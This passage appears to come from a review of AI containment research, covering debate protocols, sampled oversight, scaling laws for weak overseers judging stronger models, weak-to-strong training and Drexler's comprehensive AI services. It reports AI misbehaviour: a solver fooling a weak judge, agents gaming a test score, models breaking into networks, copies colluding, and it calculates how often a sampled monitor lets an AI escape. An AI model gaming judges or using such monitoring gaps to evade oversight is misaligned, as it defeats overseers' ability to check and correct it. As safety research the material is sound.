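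Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error is larger. Suppose exactly one of ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which. For each range, Bob gives the claim that it contains no factor a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten in the same way, his next error is about 0.01. She therefore gains very little from an argument she can't defend, and Bob can keep his low estimate for her original claim.

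Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win if she knows whether the smaller claims are true and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about those claims can't overturn the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug support the claim that it works. More than half will still support it if just under a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless, so the argument is fairly stable. A proof with 100 steps is much less stable if every step has to be right, because a 1% doubt about each step could mean that one of them is certainly wrong.

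The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but people would lose some true and useful answers. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition and the proof, but the error is a reason to be careful about relying on any new guarantee.

The estimator wins only on average over many questions, which is enough to make dishonesty a losing strategy in training. But it doesn't guarantee that the judge will reject a particular dishonest answer, and this matters for containment because that answer might be the one that causes a disaster.

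### Plans that people could not have thought of

Carlsmith considers superhuman strategies the central difficulty in restricting what an advanced AI can do. People can't block some of these strategies in advance because they couldn't have thought of them. With others, oversight fails as well, because people can't recognise the strategy as harmful while the AI is carrying it out. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster faces both problems, because they can't list all the traps beforehand and may not notice one until they have lost their queen.

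Carlsmith concludes that people would need superhuman help to restrict a superintelligence reliably. Another copy of the same AI could provide that help, but the copies might cooperate with each other, and he calls relying on such help "extremely dicey". He is more hopeful about building up to superhuman help from AIs that people already have good reason to trust, such as weaker or more specialised systems. Amplification and debate might make this possible, but people would still need evidence that the AIs involved are doing their jobs honestly.

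He therefore sees most promise in restricting early AIs that are very useful but not yet superintelligent, and using their work to prepare for stronger ones. If people can detect every harmful plan such an AI could think of, this problem goes away. However, an AI can be ordinary at most things and superhuman at one, so an overseer might understand its business advice but miss a security flaw it had hidden in a program.

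Imperfect restrictions can still be useful, because an AI with a 5% chance of getting away with something has less reason to try it than one with a 95% chance, especially if it also has an acceptable alternative.

### Reviewing only some of the actions

An overseer may be able to recognise harmful actions but not have time to look at them all, a problem Carlsmith calls oversight scarcity. Suppose the partner in the bookkeeper's firm can read only one payment in ten, chosen at random, and recognises 80% of the false payments among those read. The chance of catching a given false payment is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%.

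If the bookkeeper makes 50 false payments, and the chances of catching each are independent, there is only about a 1.5% chance that all of them get through (0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 0.015). On average, the partner misses between 11 and 12 before catching one. At $400 each, the firm loses about $4,600, which it can probably survive. But if the bookkeeper has obtained the password to the main account and can empty it with one payment, the partner has only one chance to stop it, and a 92% chance of missing it.

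Checking a sample of an AI's actions is much better at limiting repeated small harms than at preventing a single irreversible one. In Carlsmith's example, an AI needs five harmful actions to escape and the overseer checks one action in a thousand. Even if the overseer recognises every harmful action it checks, the AI escapes 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995).

The 1.5% figure also depends on why the partner misses a fifth of false payments. If the cause is occasional inattention, the figure is about right. But if there is instead a 20% chance that the partner can't recognise this bookkeeper's forgeries at all, the chance that all 50 get through is just over 20%, and reading more payments would hardly reduce it.

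An overseer that rarely catches cheating can still be useful in training, where developers can penalise the AI when it is caught. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes making the penalty larger when detection is less likely. With an 8% chance of detection, a penalty of more than 12.5 times the gain would make cheating unprofitable on average. Developers would need a good estimate of the chance of detection, and the AI would have to understand the penalty. The penalty shapes what the AI does later, so it offers little protection if the AI takes an irreversible action anyway.

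The partner could use the same time better by reading every large payment and fewer small ones. The chance of missing the payment that empties the account would fall from 92% to 20%. Overseers of an AI could review every action that would be hard to undo, but they would first have to identify those actions. That is harder than spotting a large payment, because a one-line change to a program may not look important.

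Slow review is a related problem, which Carlsmith calls oversight latency. An alarm at midnight may be no use if nobody reads it until morning. He thinks scarcity and latency are both less fundamental problems than superhuman strategies, because trusted AI overseers with enough computing power could review far more actions than people can, and much faster. Companies might still be reluctant to pay for this. An AI overseer that read every payment immediately would also still have a 20% chance of missing the one that emptied the account, unless it was better than the partner at recognising a forgery.

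## How well do overseers do in experiments?

We invented the 80% chance that the bookkeeper's partner would recognise a forgery. Researchers have begun to measure the equivalent figure for AI, mostly by having a weaker language model watch or judge a stronger one and counting how often the weaker model is right. For containment, we most need to know how quickly this success rate falls as the capability gap between the two models grows.

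In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how well overseers do. Scalable oversight means methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, for how performance changes as models become more capable.

### Ratings for overseers and AIs

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, which is an AI trying to get past it. They use the Elo rating system from chess, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and the AI has a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

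p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind, 9% if 400 behind, and 1% if 800 behind.

Each model has a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It also has two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as the AI being overseen. Engels and colleagues expect the general rating to affect the game ratings only within a certain range. For example, a toddler who gets slightly cleverer still can't play chess, and two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw. Within that range, they assume a straight-line relationship between the general rating and each game rating, and the slope shows how much general ability helps in that role. If the overseer's line is steeper than the AI's, oversight gets easier as both become more capable.

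### The four games

The researchers tested 14 language models, though not every model played every game. In all four games, at least one model had instructions to mislead the overseer or argue for a wrong answer.

In Mafia, a party game, one player is secretly a killer and the other five, the overseers, have to identify the killer through discussion and voting. In Debate, the overseer is the judge, and two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds. Some of the questions were about an article that the judge couldn't read.

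Backdoor Code comes closest to a pure test of skill. The AI adds a hidden fault to a program, and the overseer reads the whole program and decides whether it has been tampered with. More capable AIs won more often, but only because more of their altered programs worked as intended. The faults that worked were no harder for the overseer to spot.

The last game, Wargames, is a role-play about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI trying to escape, another plays the company's monitoring system, and a third narrates what happens over five simulated months. The monitor doesn't see the AI's plans. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out.

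### Oversight in successive steps

If an AI is too capable for its overseer, people could try to oversee it in stages. A trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each stage is easier than overseeing the strongest AI directly, but every stage has to succeed.

Suppose general ability helps both sides equally, point for point. Their formula for the chance of getting through n equal steps can then be written as

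P(n) = [1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

where G is the total gap in general rating, and A is the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general rating.

Take a gap of 800 points in a game that favours the overseer by 600. In a single step, the overseer is effectively 200 points behind, so it has a 24% chance. With four steps, each gap is only 200 points, and the overseer is 400 points ahead after counting its advantage. It wins each step 91% of the time and all four 68% of the time. Adding more steps eventually makes things worse:

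| Number of steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 65% |
| 20 | 46% |

If the game favours neither side, an overseer facing the same 800-point gap has a 1% chance of winning in one step and about a 0.3% chance in four. Dividing the gap into steps therefore helps only when the game favours the overseer over an equally capable AI.

The formula also assumes that an AI becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. None of the four games tests this, because each covers only a single step. If an overseer wrongly trusted a misaligned AI, that AI would oversee the next step, and the chances of successful oversight in later steps would be much worse than the formula predicts.

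Engels and colleagues used the lines they had fitted for each game to estimate the overseer's success across a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps:

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps both sides, the AI more | 10.0% |
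| Wargames | Helps the overseer, hardly affects the AI | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate adds almost nothing to guessing. It seems to do far better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, better debaters were no better at fooling a given judge, at least among the models tested.

These figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap in the experiments was 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest AIs did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate depends on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data, and we can't tell whether they do.

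Even the best of these estimates falls far short of what people demand of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite a US safety standard under which a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage must be below one in 10,000 per year. Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If it worked 90% of the time and any failure was permanent, they would more likely than not have lost control by the seventh generation (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

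### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Most other experiments on oversight study debate. Many of the early ones used questions about a long passage of text that only the debaters had read. One debater always had to argue for a wrong answer, and so tried to mislead the judge. Researchers usually compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

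Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that debate helped human judges more than consultancy did when the debaters were skilled people. Khan and colleagues (2024) then used language models as both debaters and judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that in these experiments debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that the judges did better still when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive.

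Part of debate's advantage over a lone adviser may have come from the judge trusting the adviser too readily. The AI judge in an earlier study believed the adviser about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better-calibrated judge and still found that training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

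A larger problem is that these judges mainly lacked information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank when researchers let the judge read the passage. This suggests that the debaters helped largely by finding the relevant evidence.

The difference matters a great deal when the agent is superintelligent. At the water treatment plant, an overseer who is a competent chemist only needs to be told about the faulty chlorine sensor, which a second AI can do in one sentence. But if the agent's plan relied on chemistry that no person understands, the overseer couldn't tell whether the water would be safe, even with every sensor reading and calculation from the second AI. Supplying the missing facts fixes a shortage of information but not a shortage of skill, which grows as the agent becomes more capable.

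### Judges who can see the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. In many of these tasks, the judge had all the information and was at a disadvantage only because it was a weaker model. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin, and it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

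Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it acted as critic. The critic could agree or disagree, and nobody told either copy to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic problems by itself, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%.

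Debate raised the judge's score in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

The researchers found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge had to check what the critic said. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B met neither condition. When it reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, and it tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. If the rule does hold, a superintelligent critic would easily meet the first condition, but the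 judge couldn't check arguments it was unable to follow.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people across five experiments, as well as models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing from a single adviser did not improve it. Groups of people did better when the researchers combined their answers by weighted voting, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

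This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes even when one side is trying to mislead them. However, the judges chose between only two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also lacked knowledge more than ability. For example, one question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, which anyone could answer with a good history book.

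The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could have been due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a less combative method, in which two advisers work through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

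### Training an AI against a weak judge

In the experiments so far, the judge's verdict had no effect on the AI. In training, an AI is rewarded for whatever the judge approves, so it may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

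Without a critic, the solver became better at convincing the judge while its answers got worse. When the researchers trained the same model to act as a critic too, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept most of what it had learned. The best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). A critic could also make up for a poorer judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered, adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

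This is probably the best evidence so far that debate can work when the judge lacks skill and the solver has an incentive to fool it. But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every exchange by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its word count. Kenton and colleagues think an AI trained this way will fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. A word limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

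In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whatever it was. The critic learned this only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise the right verdict itself. An honest and capable assistant is evidently not enough if it can't persuade the judge of the truth.

The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Training soon overrode the instruction, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. They describe this as a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is much weaker than a goal of the model's own, which the model could hide during training.

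Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a similar benefit without training the models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and selected the ones a weaker judge rated best. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference, but with only 28 problems, a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

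### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

An overseer might not need to judge every action correctly if the AI can learn what the overseer meant. Burns and colleagues (2023) called this weak-to-strong generalisation. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their method, which compares three models:

1. A small model, trained on correct answers, acts as the teacher.
2. A large model trains only on the teacher's answers, including its mistakes.
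3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct answers, to show how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 0.6 of the gap.

A student can do better than its teacher because it may already know a lot about the subject. The teacher's answers then only have to show the student which question to answer. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, the student is unlikely to copy them. In these experiments, the teacher sees the same examples as the student, so it lacks skill rather than information, and the student isn't trying to mislead anyone.

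The method can fail badly when the data changes. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that a student trained in the simplest way often did worse than its teacher on data unlike its training data. They got much better results by combining several teachers and learning which ones to trust. This weakness matters for containment because an advanced agent would often face situations its overseers had not prepared it for.

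In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with half a billion parameters supervised a student with four billion on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

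That is close to the maximum, but the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, so they may have fitted their methods to that test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. When the researchers tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect this was because they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, rather than because the method can't work.

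The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers hadn't predicted any of them. People could catch this because they had the correct answers and could read the agents' work. They would have neither advantage if they used the method for its real purpose, which is to supervise an AI on questions people can't answer.

### Why the tests use questions with known answers

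In all of these studies, researchers need to know the right answer to count an overseer's mistakes, so they choose questions that a person or a computer can already settle and hide the answer from the overseer. This is a sensible way to imitate the problem, and it lets them test a weak model on questions it really lacks the skill to answer. But it leaves out plans whose consequences nobody can work out, which would make a superintelligent-level agent hardest to oversee.

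The gaps in skill between overseer and AI are also modest. The judge in the 2026 training experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, and the solver about three-quarters. Kenton and colleagues accept that people overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways. They also suggest that small gaps may be realistic if each generation of AI judges the next. Oversight would then depend heavily on whether the first judge is trustworthy and whether trust passes from one generation to the next, which the experiments don't test.

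There is also little experience outside the laboratory to fill in what the experiments leave out. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

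## How would comprehensive AI services, already in place, change the odds?

An overseer's chance of stopping a misaligned agent depends heavily on how much less capable it is than the agent. Researchers have mostly taken this gap as given and looked for ways to cope with it. Drexler expects the gap to be small, because people could use services about as capable as the agent to oversee it and to defend themselves. We don't know whether such services will arrive before the agent, or far enough ahead of it, but we can ask how much they would help if they did.

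### General ability without a general agent

In his 2018 talk, Drexler started from how people build AI today, instead of from an abstract picture of a rational agent. AI research and development consists of many separate tasks, such as devising training methods, searching for better network designs and testing products. If AI can eventually do any human task, it will be able to do these too, and each improvement will help produce the next.

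In Drexler's version of this rapid progress, one service proposes a new training method, another tests it, and the result goes into the next generation of services. No system has to modify itself, whereas other writers had often pictured such progress as one AI rewriting itself.

The collection is comprehensive because it includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a wind farm operator wants a service to plan its repairs, and none exists. A development service takes the operator's requirements, builds a candidate, tests it and delivers the finished product. The collection can therefore do whatever a general agent could, although each service performs only its own task.

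A finished product doesn't need to keep learning. Drexler compares such a product to a brilliant scientist who can still solve hard problems after taking a drug that blocks new long-term memories. Developers can freeze a trained system in the same way, so customers use exactly the version the developers tested.

The safety argument depends on these tasks being bounded in time, resources and scope. Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help achieve almost any goal. Drexler accepts this for goals with no end point. But a service that must design a bridge by Friday on a fixed budget gains nothing from buying a steelworks that will pay for itself in ten years.

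A deadline doesn't rule out every bad shortcut, though. If the design service could take over a neighbour's computers on Wednesday, it might have a better bridge design by Friday. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were also working on test tasks with an end point. Developers therefore can't rely on the task's description alone to keep a service within its limits, and also have to enforce those limits from outside.

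A general agent looks most attractive for projects that seem too big for services. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler suggests organising such work as companies and governments already do. Competing models propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose a plan with help from AI advisers, specialised systems carry out the steps within a budget, and other systems monitor the results. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his more recent restatement, he points out that people reached the Moon this way, without anyone understanding the whole project.

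Narrow services are easy to test but hard to combine into something as good as a single capable agent. Broader services are easier to combine, but each one is more like the agent that people wanted to avoid.

### Overseers with tools near the agent's level

An agent is most dangerous if it can do things that nobody else can counter. Bostrom called such abilities "superpowers", and his examples include hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. Drexler stresses that superpowers are by definition relative. An agent has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time.

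For example, an AI that could break into any network in 2019 would have had the hacking superpower. But if thousands of equally capable services had already searched those networks, and people had fixed the flaws the services found, the same AI would be one skilled hacker among many.

AI services would partly answer Carlsmith's worry about plans that people can't recognise as harmful. A beginner at chess may not see a grandmaster's trap, but a second grandmaster advising the beginner often will. Services could criticise an agent's plans, work out the consequences and suggest alternatives. They could also look for signs that the agent was planning much further ahead than its task required.

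Drexler also emphasises a model that predicts what people would approve of. Developers would train it on news, history, fiction, law and advice columns, which record how people have reacted to an enormous number of actions. At the water treatment plant, it could flag that residents would object to the lower chlorine dose, even if nobody had told the agent to consider them.

Four years after his report, Drexler concluded in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that large language models already provide such predictions. An AI that consulted one could learn, for instance, that people would not accept forced brain surgery to make them happy. However, the training data mostly record reactions to things people understood, so if nobody has worked out what a plan would do, overseers first need a service that can work it out.

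People also have to be able to trust these services. Drexler proposes having many different services check each other, which works only if they don't collude or miss the same errors.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a boxed agent submits a harmful plan for approval, and a single objection is enough to stop it. We can use the rating formula that Engels and colleagues used to estimate the chance that a reviewer recognises the harm, assuming neither side's role gives it an advantage. We will use invented rating gaps: unaided people are 800 points behind the agent, previous-generation services are 200 points behind, and the newest services are level with it.

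| Who reviews the plan | Gap in rating | Chance that one reviewer objects | Chance that at least one of ten objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 800 | 1% | 10% |
| Services a generation behind | 200 | 24% | 94% |
| Services at the agent's level | 0 | 50% | 99.9% |

A reviewer as capable as the agent still misses half of its harmful plans. Adding reviewers makes up for this, and ten services a generation behind the agent catch many more of these plans than one service as capable as the agent. This is encouraging because people are more likely to have slightly older services than equally capable ones, and can run many at once.

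However, the last column assumes that the reviewers' chances of noticing a problem are independent, and ten copies of the same model might be little better than one. Adding people helps in roughly the way the column assumes when they are searching a beach for a lost ring, but a hundred beginners voting on each chess move would still lose to a grandmaster. As with the forgeries that the bookkeeper's partner couldn't recognise, more reviewing wouldn't help against a plan that relied on an idea none of the services could grasp.

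Additional reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly objects to 2% of harmless plans, ten of them will stop about 18% of those plans (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). Requiring two objections instead of one would reduce this to under 2%. Services at the agent's level would still stop 99% of harmful plans, but those a generation behind would stop only 73%. People could therefore require two objections, and interrupt little useful work, without missing many harmful plans if the services were close to the agent's level.

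### Defences built before the agent exists

The builders of a box have to prepare for an attacker more capable than any they have met. Drexler proposes using AI services to simulate such an attacker in advance. A "red team" of services would look for ways to attack, and a "blue team" would design defences. People would then build the defences that withstand the red team's attacks with an ample margin of safety.

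He suggests making the simulated contest unequal in two ways. The attackers get the benefit of the doubt about what is technically possible, so they might have weapons nobody has invented yet. The defenders get far more resources, because he expects a prepared civilisation to have far more than a new agent. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes these exercises as war games in boxed simulators. Boxing still matters here because a red team's best attack plans would be very dangerous if they leaked.

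GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's Zero Energy network at a typical cost of $168. A company that could run the same model against its own network first could look for flaws at a similar cost. It would still have to fix the important flaws before an attacker found them, and repeat the search whenever a stronger model appeared.

Drexler also cites seL4 as evidence that practical operating systems can already have "unhackable" security guarantees. "Unhackable" is too strong, since the proofs depend on assumptions about the hardware and setup. But such proofs could become much more common. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that AI will increasingly write programs together with computer-checkable proofs that they work.

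People would need to put the defences in place before a dangerous agent appeared, then keep watching for threats. Drexler wants enough surveillance to put a reliable upper limit on what an untrusted actor could physically do. For instance, if inspectors established that a laboratory had too little equipment to make a dangerous quantity of some toxin, they could rule out that attack without knowing the goals of the laboratory's AI. This resembles the "AI enforcement" in Barrett and Baum's definition of containment, which can succeed even after an agent has left its box.

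The political difficulties are considerable. Drexler acknowledges that crude security measures might require strong interventions or strict limits on people's physical resources, but hopes well-designed ones would be milder. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* suggests ways to reveal specific facts while protecting other secrets, such as automatic redaction, limits on what inspectors can ask, and access that requires several parties' permission. It is still unclear who would control the security services, or why rival governments would trust them to be impartial.

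Drexler argues for cooperation because AI could make everyone so much richer that fighting over shares would make little sense. Suppose a country has half the world's resources and AI increases the total a thousandfold. If the country keeps its half, its wealth doubles about 10 times. If it seizes 90%, its wealth doubles about 10.8 times. If each doubling is equally valuable, and failure would leave the country no better off than today, trying to seize 90% is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 92%. But governments also fear what a rival might do with its half, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that abundance alone would not remove this fear. Countries would also need reliable defences.

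### Small boxes between components

When developers build a system out of separate services, they can control what passes between the services. Drexler argues that they can do this even if nobody understands what happens inside each service, as is usually the case with neural networks.

A component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. A clever component can infer some things that nobody told it, but it couldn't, for instance, reconstruct a Wikipedia article from physics data that contained no language. Developers can also limit a component's memory and computing time, as they would in any box, or restrict its size and therefore how much it can store.

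Existing AI services can also supply an ability from outside, so a component doesn't need to develop it internally. Suppose a system that designs medicines has to send each molecule to a separate service to check whether it is toxic. Developers can test the toxicity service by itself and see every time the system uses it. In one of Drexler's examples, a system that organises food production would naturally call on services for preparing and delivering food. A warning should go off if it starts requesting instructions for making neurotoxins that could be delivered in food. A single agent with all these abilities built in might leave no visible sign that it was using them.

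Drexler also expects competition to remove activities that don't help with a component's task, because computing time costs money. He writes that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Elsewhere he makes the narrower claim that a component's unknown activities won't be both costly and irrelevant to its objectives. That claim doesn't rule out unwanted behaviour that costs very little, or that improves the component's score, as cheating on a test would.

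AI has developed in a way that makes some of these controls harder to apply. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* acknowledges that Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one large language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* explains why using one general model is so much cheaper. Suppose a company could either train a system from scratch for each task, at $1 trillion each, or spend $999 billion on one general model, called a foundation model, and $1 billion adapting it to each task. Ten services would cost $10 trillion the first way and about $1 trillion the second.

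A translation service built on a foundation model starts with a lot of knowledge it doesn't need, such as chemistry, though developers can still control its memory, budget and communications. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that companies will compress models after adapting them, since smaller models are cheaper to run, and compression might remove much of the translator's knowledge of chemistry.

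Many services are built on the same few foundation models and may inherit their flaws. On the other hand, only a few companies can afford to develop the best foundation models, so regulators have fewer companies to watch. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests that these effects may roughly cancel out, although that is only a guess.

### Less demand for a risky agent

Drexler thinks most customers would have little reason to want a powerful agent with open-ended goals if services could already do its work. In the earlier example, connecting an agent to the internet earned its developer an extra $50 million a year, with an expected cost of $10 million from accidents. If the developer could already earn $45 million of that from safer services, the agent would add only $5 million. Connecting it would then lose money on average, so the developer would have a selfish reason not to.

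Speed is one reason people might still hand over control. Drexler accepts that in markets and on battlefields, AI may have to make tactical decisions faster than people can. But he argues that strategic decisions usually leave people enough time to compare options with advice from AI services, so there is much less pressure to delegate those decisions.

The argument is weaker for people who want something other than ordinary work. Someone trying to seize power might want an agent because it pursues an open-ended goal, and some researchers want to be the first to build one. In 2019, Drexler thought that somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* adds that language models may have made such agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people seem likely to develop them even though services have made them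 less valuable.

Some ordinary work may also favour a very general system. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* gives the example of an AI chief executive, which might benefit from being far more general than any person. Customers in 2026 buy systems called agents, though *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that these mostly organise task-focused work and don't pursue goals of their own. That is a fair description of what customers are buying, but lower demand for open-ended agents removes only part of the risk, because the agents in OpenAI's incidents were also doing task-focused work.

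### Why AI as a whole will not be in a box

AI research is spread across many organisations, and a developer can run many copies of a system and adapt them to different jobs. Any particular AI will therefore exist alongside many others whose combined abilities exceed its own. Drexler finds it difficult to imagine a plausible scenario with more AI capability inside a box than outside it. He calls the usual picture of boxing, with one powerful AI inside and only humans outside, an "idealization".

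Abundant AI services make supervision easier, but they also make it unrealistic to isolate AI as a whole. Overseers can have capable AI help only if that AI is not boxed itself. Services that inspect networks, advise governments and review an agent's plans all need wide channels to the outside world, and together they would have most of the influence that people once hoped to contain by boxing.

Developers can still box a particular agent, and AI services might make the box work better. A gatekeeper who doesn't understand why the agent wants another connection could ask several services what that connection would let it do. But an agent that got out might also hire services to write software or rent computers, much as a human customer would, unless the providers checked who was asking and why. Drexler notes that an agent or an organisation can use services to gather power even if the services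 have no such goal.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a "sandbox economy", in which AI agents trade with each other, and examines how easily trouble there could spread to the human economy. It predicts that, unless people change course, a vast economy of this kind will emerge by accident, probably with few barriers around it. It suggests that high-risk sectors might require agents to go through a sealed sandbox before release, while low-risk ones might not. Boxing would then be a stage in testing an agent, which is also the purpose Babcock and colleagues had in mind.

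In some cases there might be no single agent to put in a box. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", in which general ability comes from a network of agents with complementary skills. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, already help AI systems work with outside tools. If connecting agents becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than its safety infrastructure.

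Drexler also warned that services might together behave like a dangerous agent, even if none did alone. He thinks developers could prevent this more easily than they could confine a self-modifying agent, because the components are stable and developers can learn which arrangements cause trouble. That seems reasonable for a system that one company designs and tests, but it is less reassuring for a network that nobody designed, where the owners of each part may never see the whole.

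### What services add to the danger

Drexler accepts that services bring serious risks. If they can do any task, they could build a dangerous agent for a customer who lacks the skill to make one. There is no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent, so a customer might end up with an unsafe agent without meaning to. Services would also help people who intend harm, for example by finding flaws in a hospital's network.

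Other harmful services could be popular. Drexler mentions games that AI has made more addictive, and messages designed to appeal to people whether or not the messages are true. Defences against attackers would help little, because the people harmed would have welcomed the service. Oversight could also weaken if people came to prefer the adviser that most often told them their plans were safe.

*Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* reports that language models have made all these risks more concrete and urgent. Drexler expects the greatest threat to come from people who are irresponsible, malicious or seeking power. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* therefore argues that even with a perfect method for giving AI safe goals, the world would still need defences against AI built by people who chose not to use it.

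Services could therefore make each dangerous agent easier to contain and still increase the overall risk. Suppose that without services, two dangerous agents would appear, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19%. If services cut the risk from each agent to 1% but also led people to build 30 of them, the chance would rise to 26%. With these figures, services reduce the overall risk only if they lead to fewer than 21 agents. If service providers checked their orders and refused half of the 30, and the customers couldn't go elsewhere, the chance would fall to 14%.

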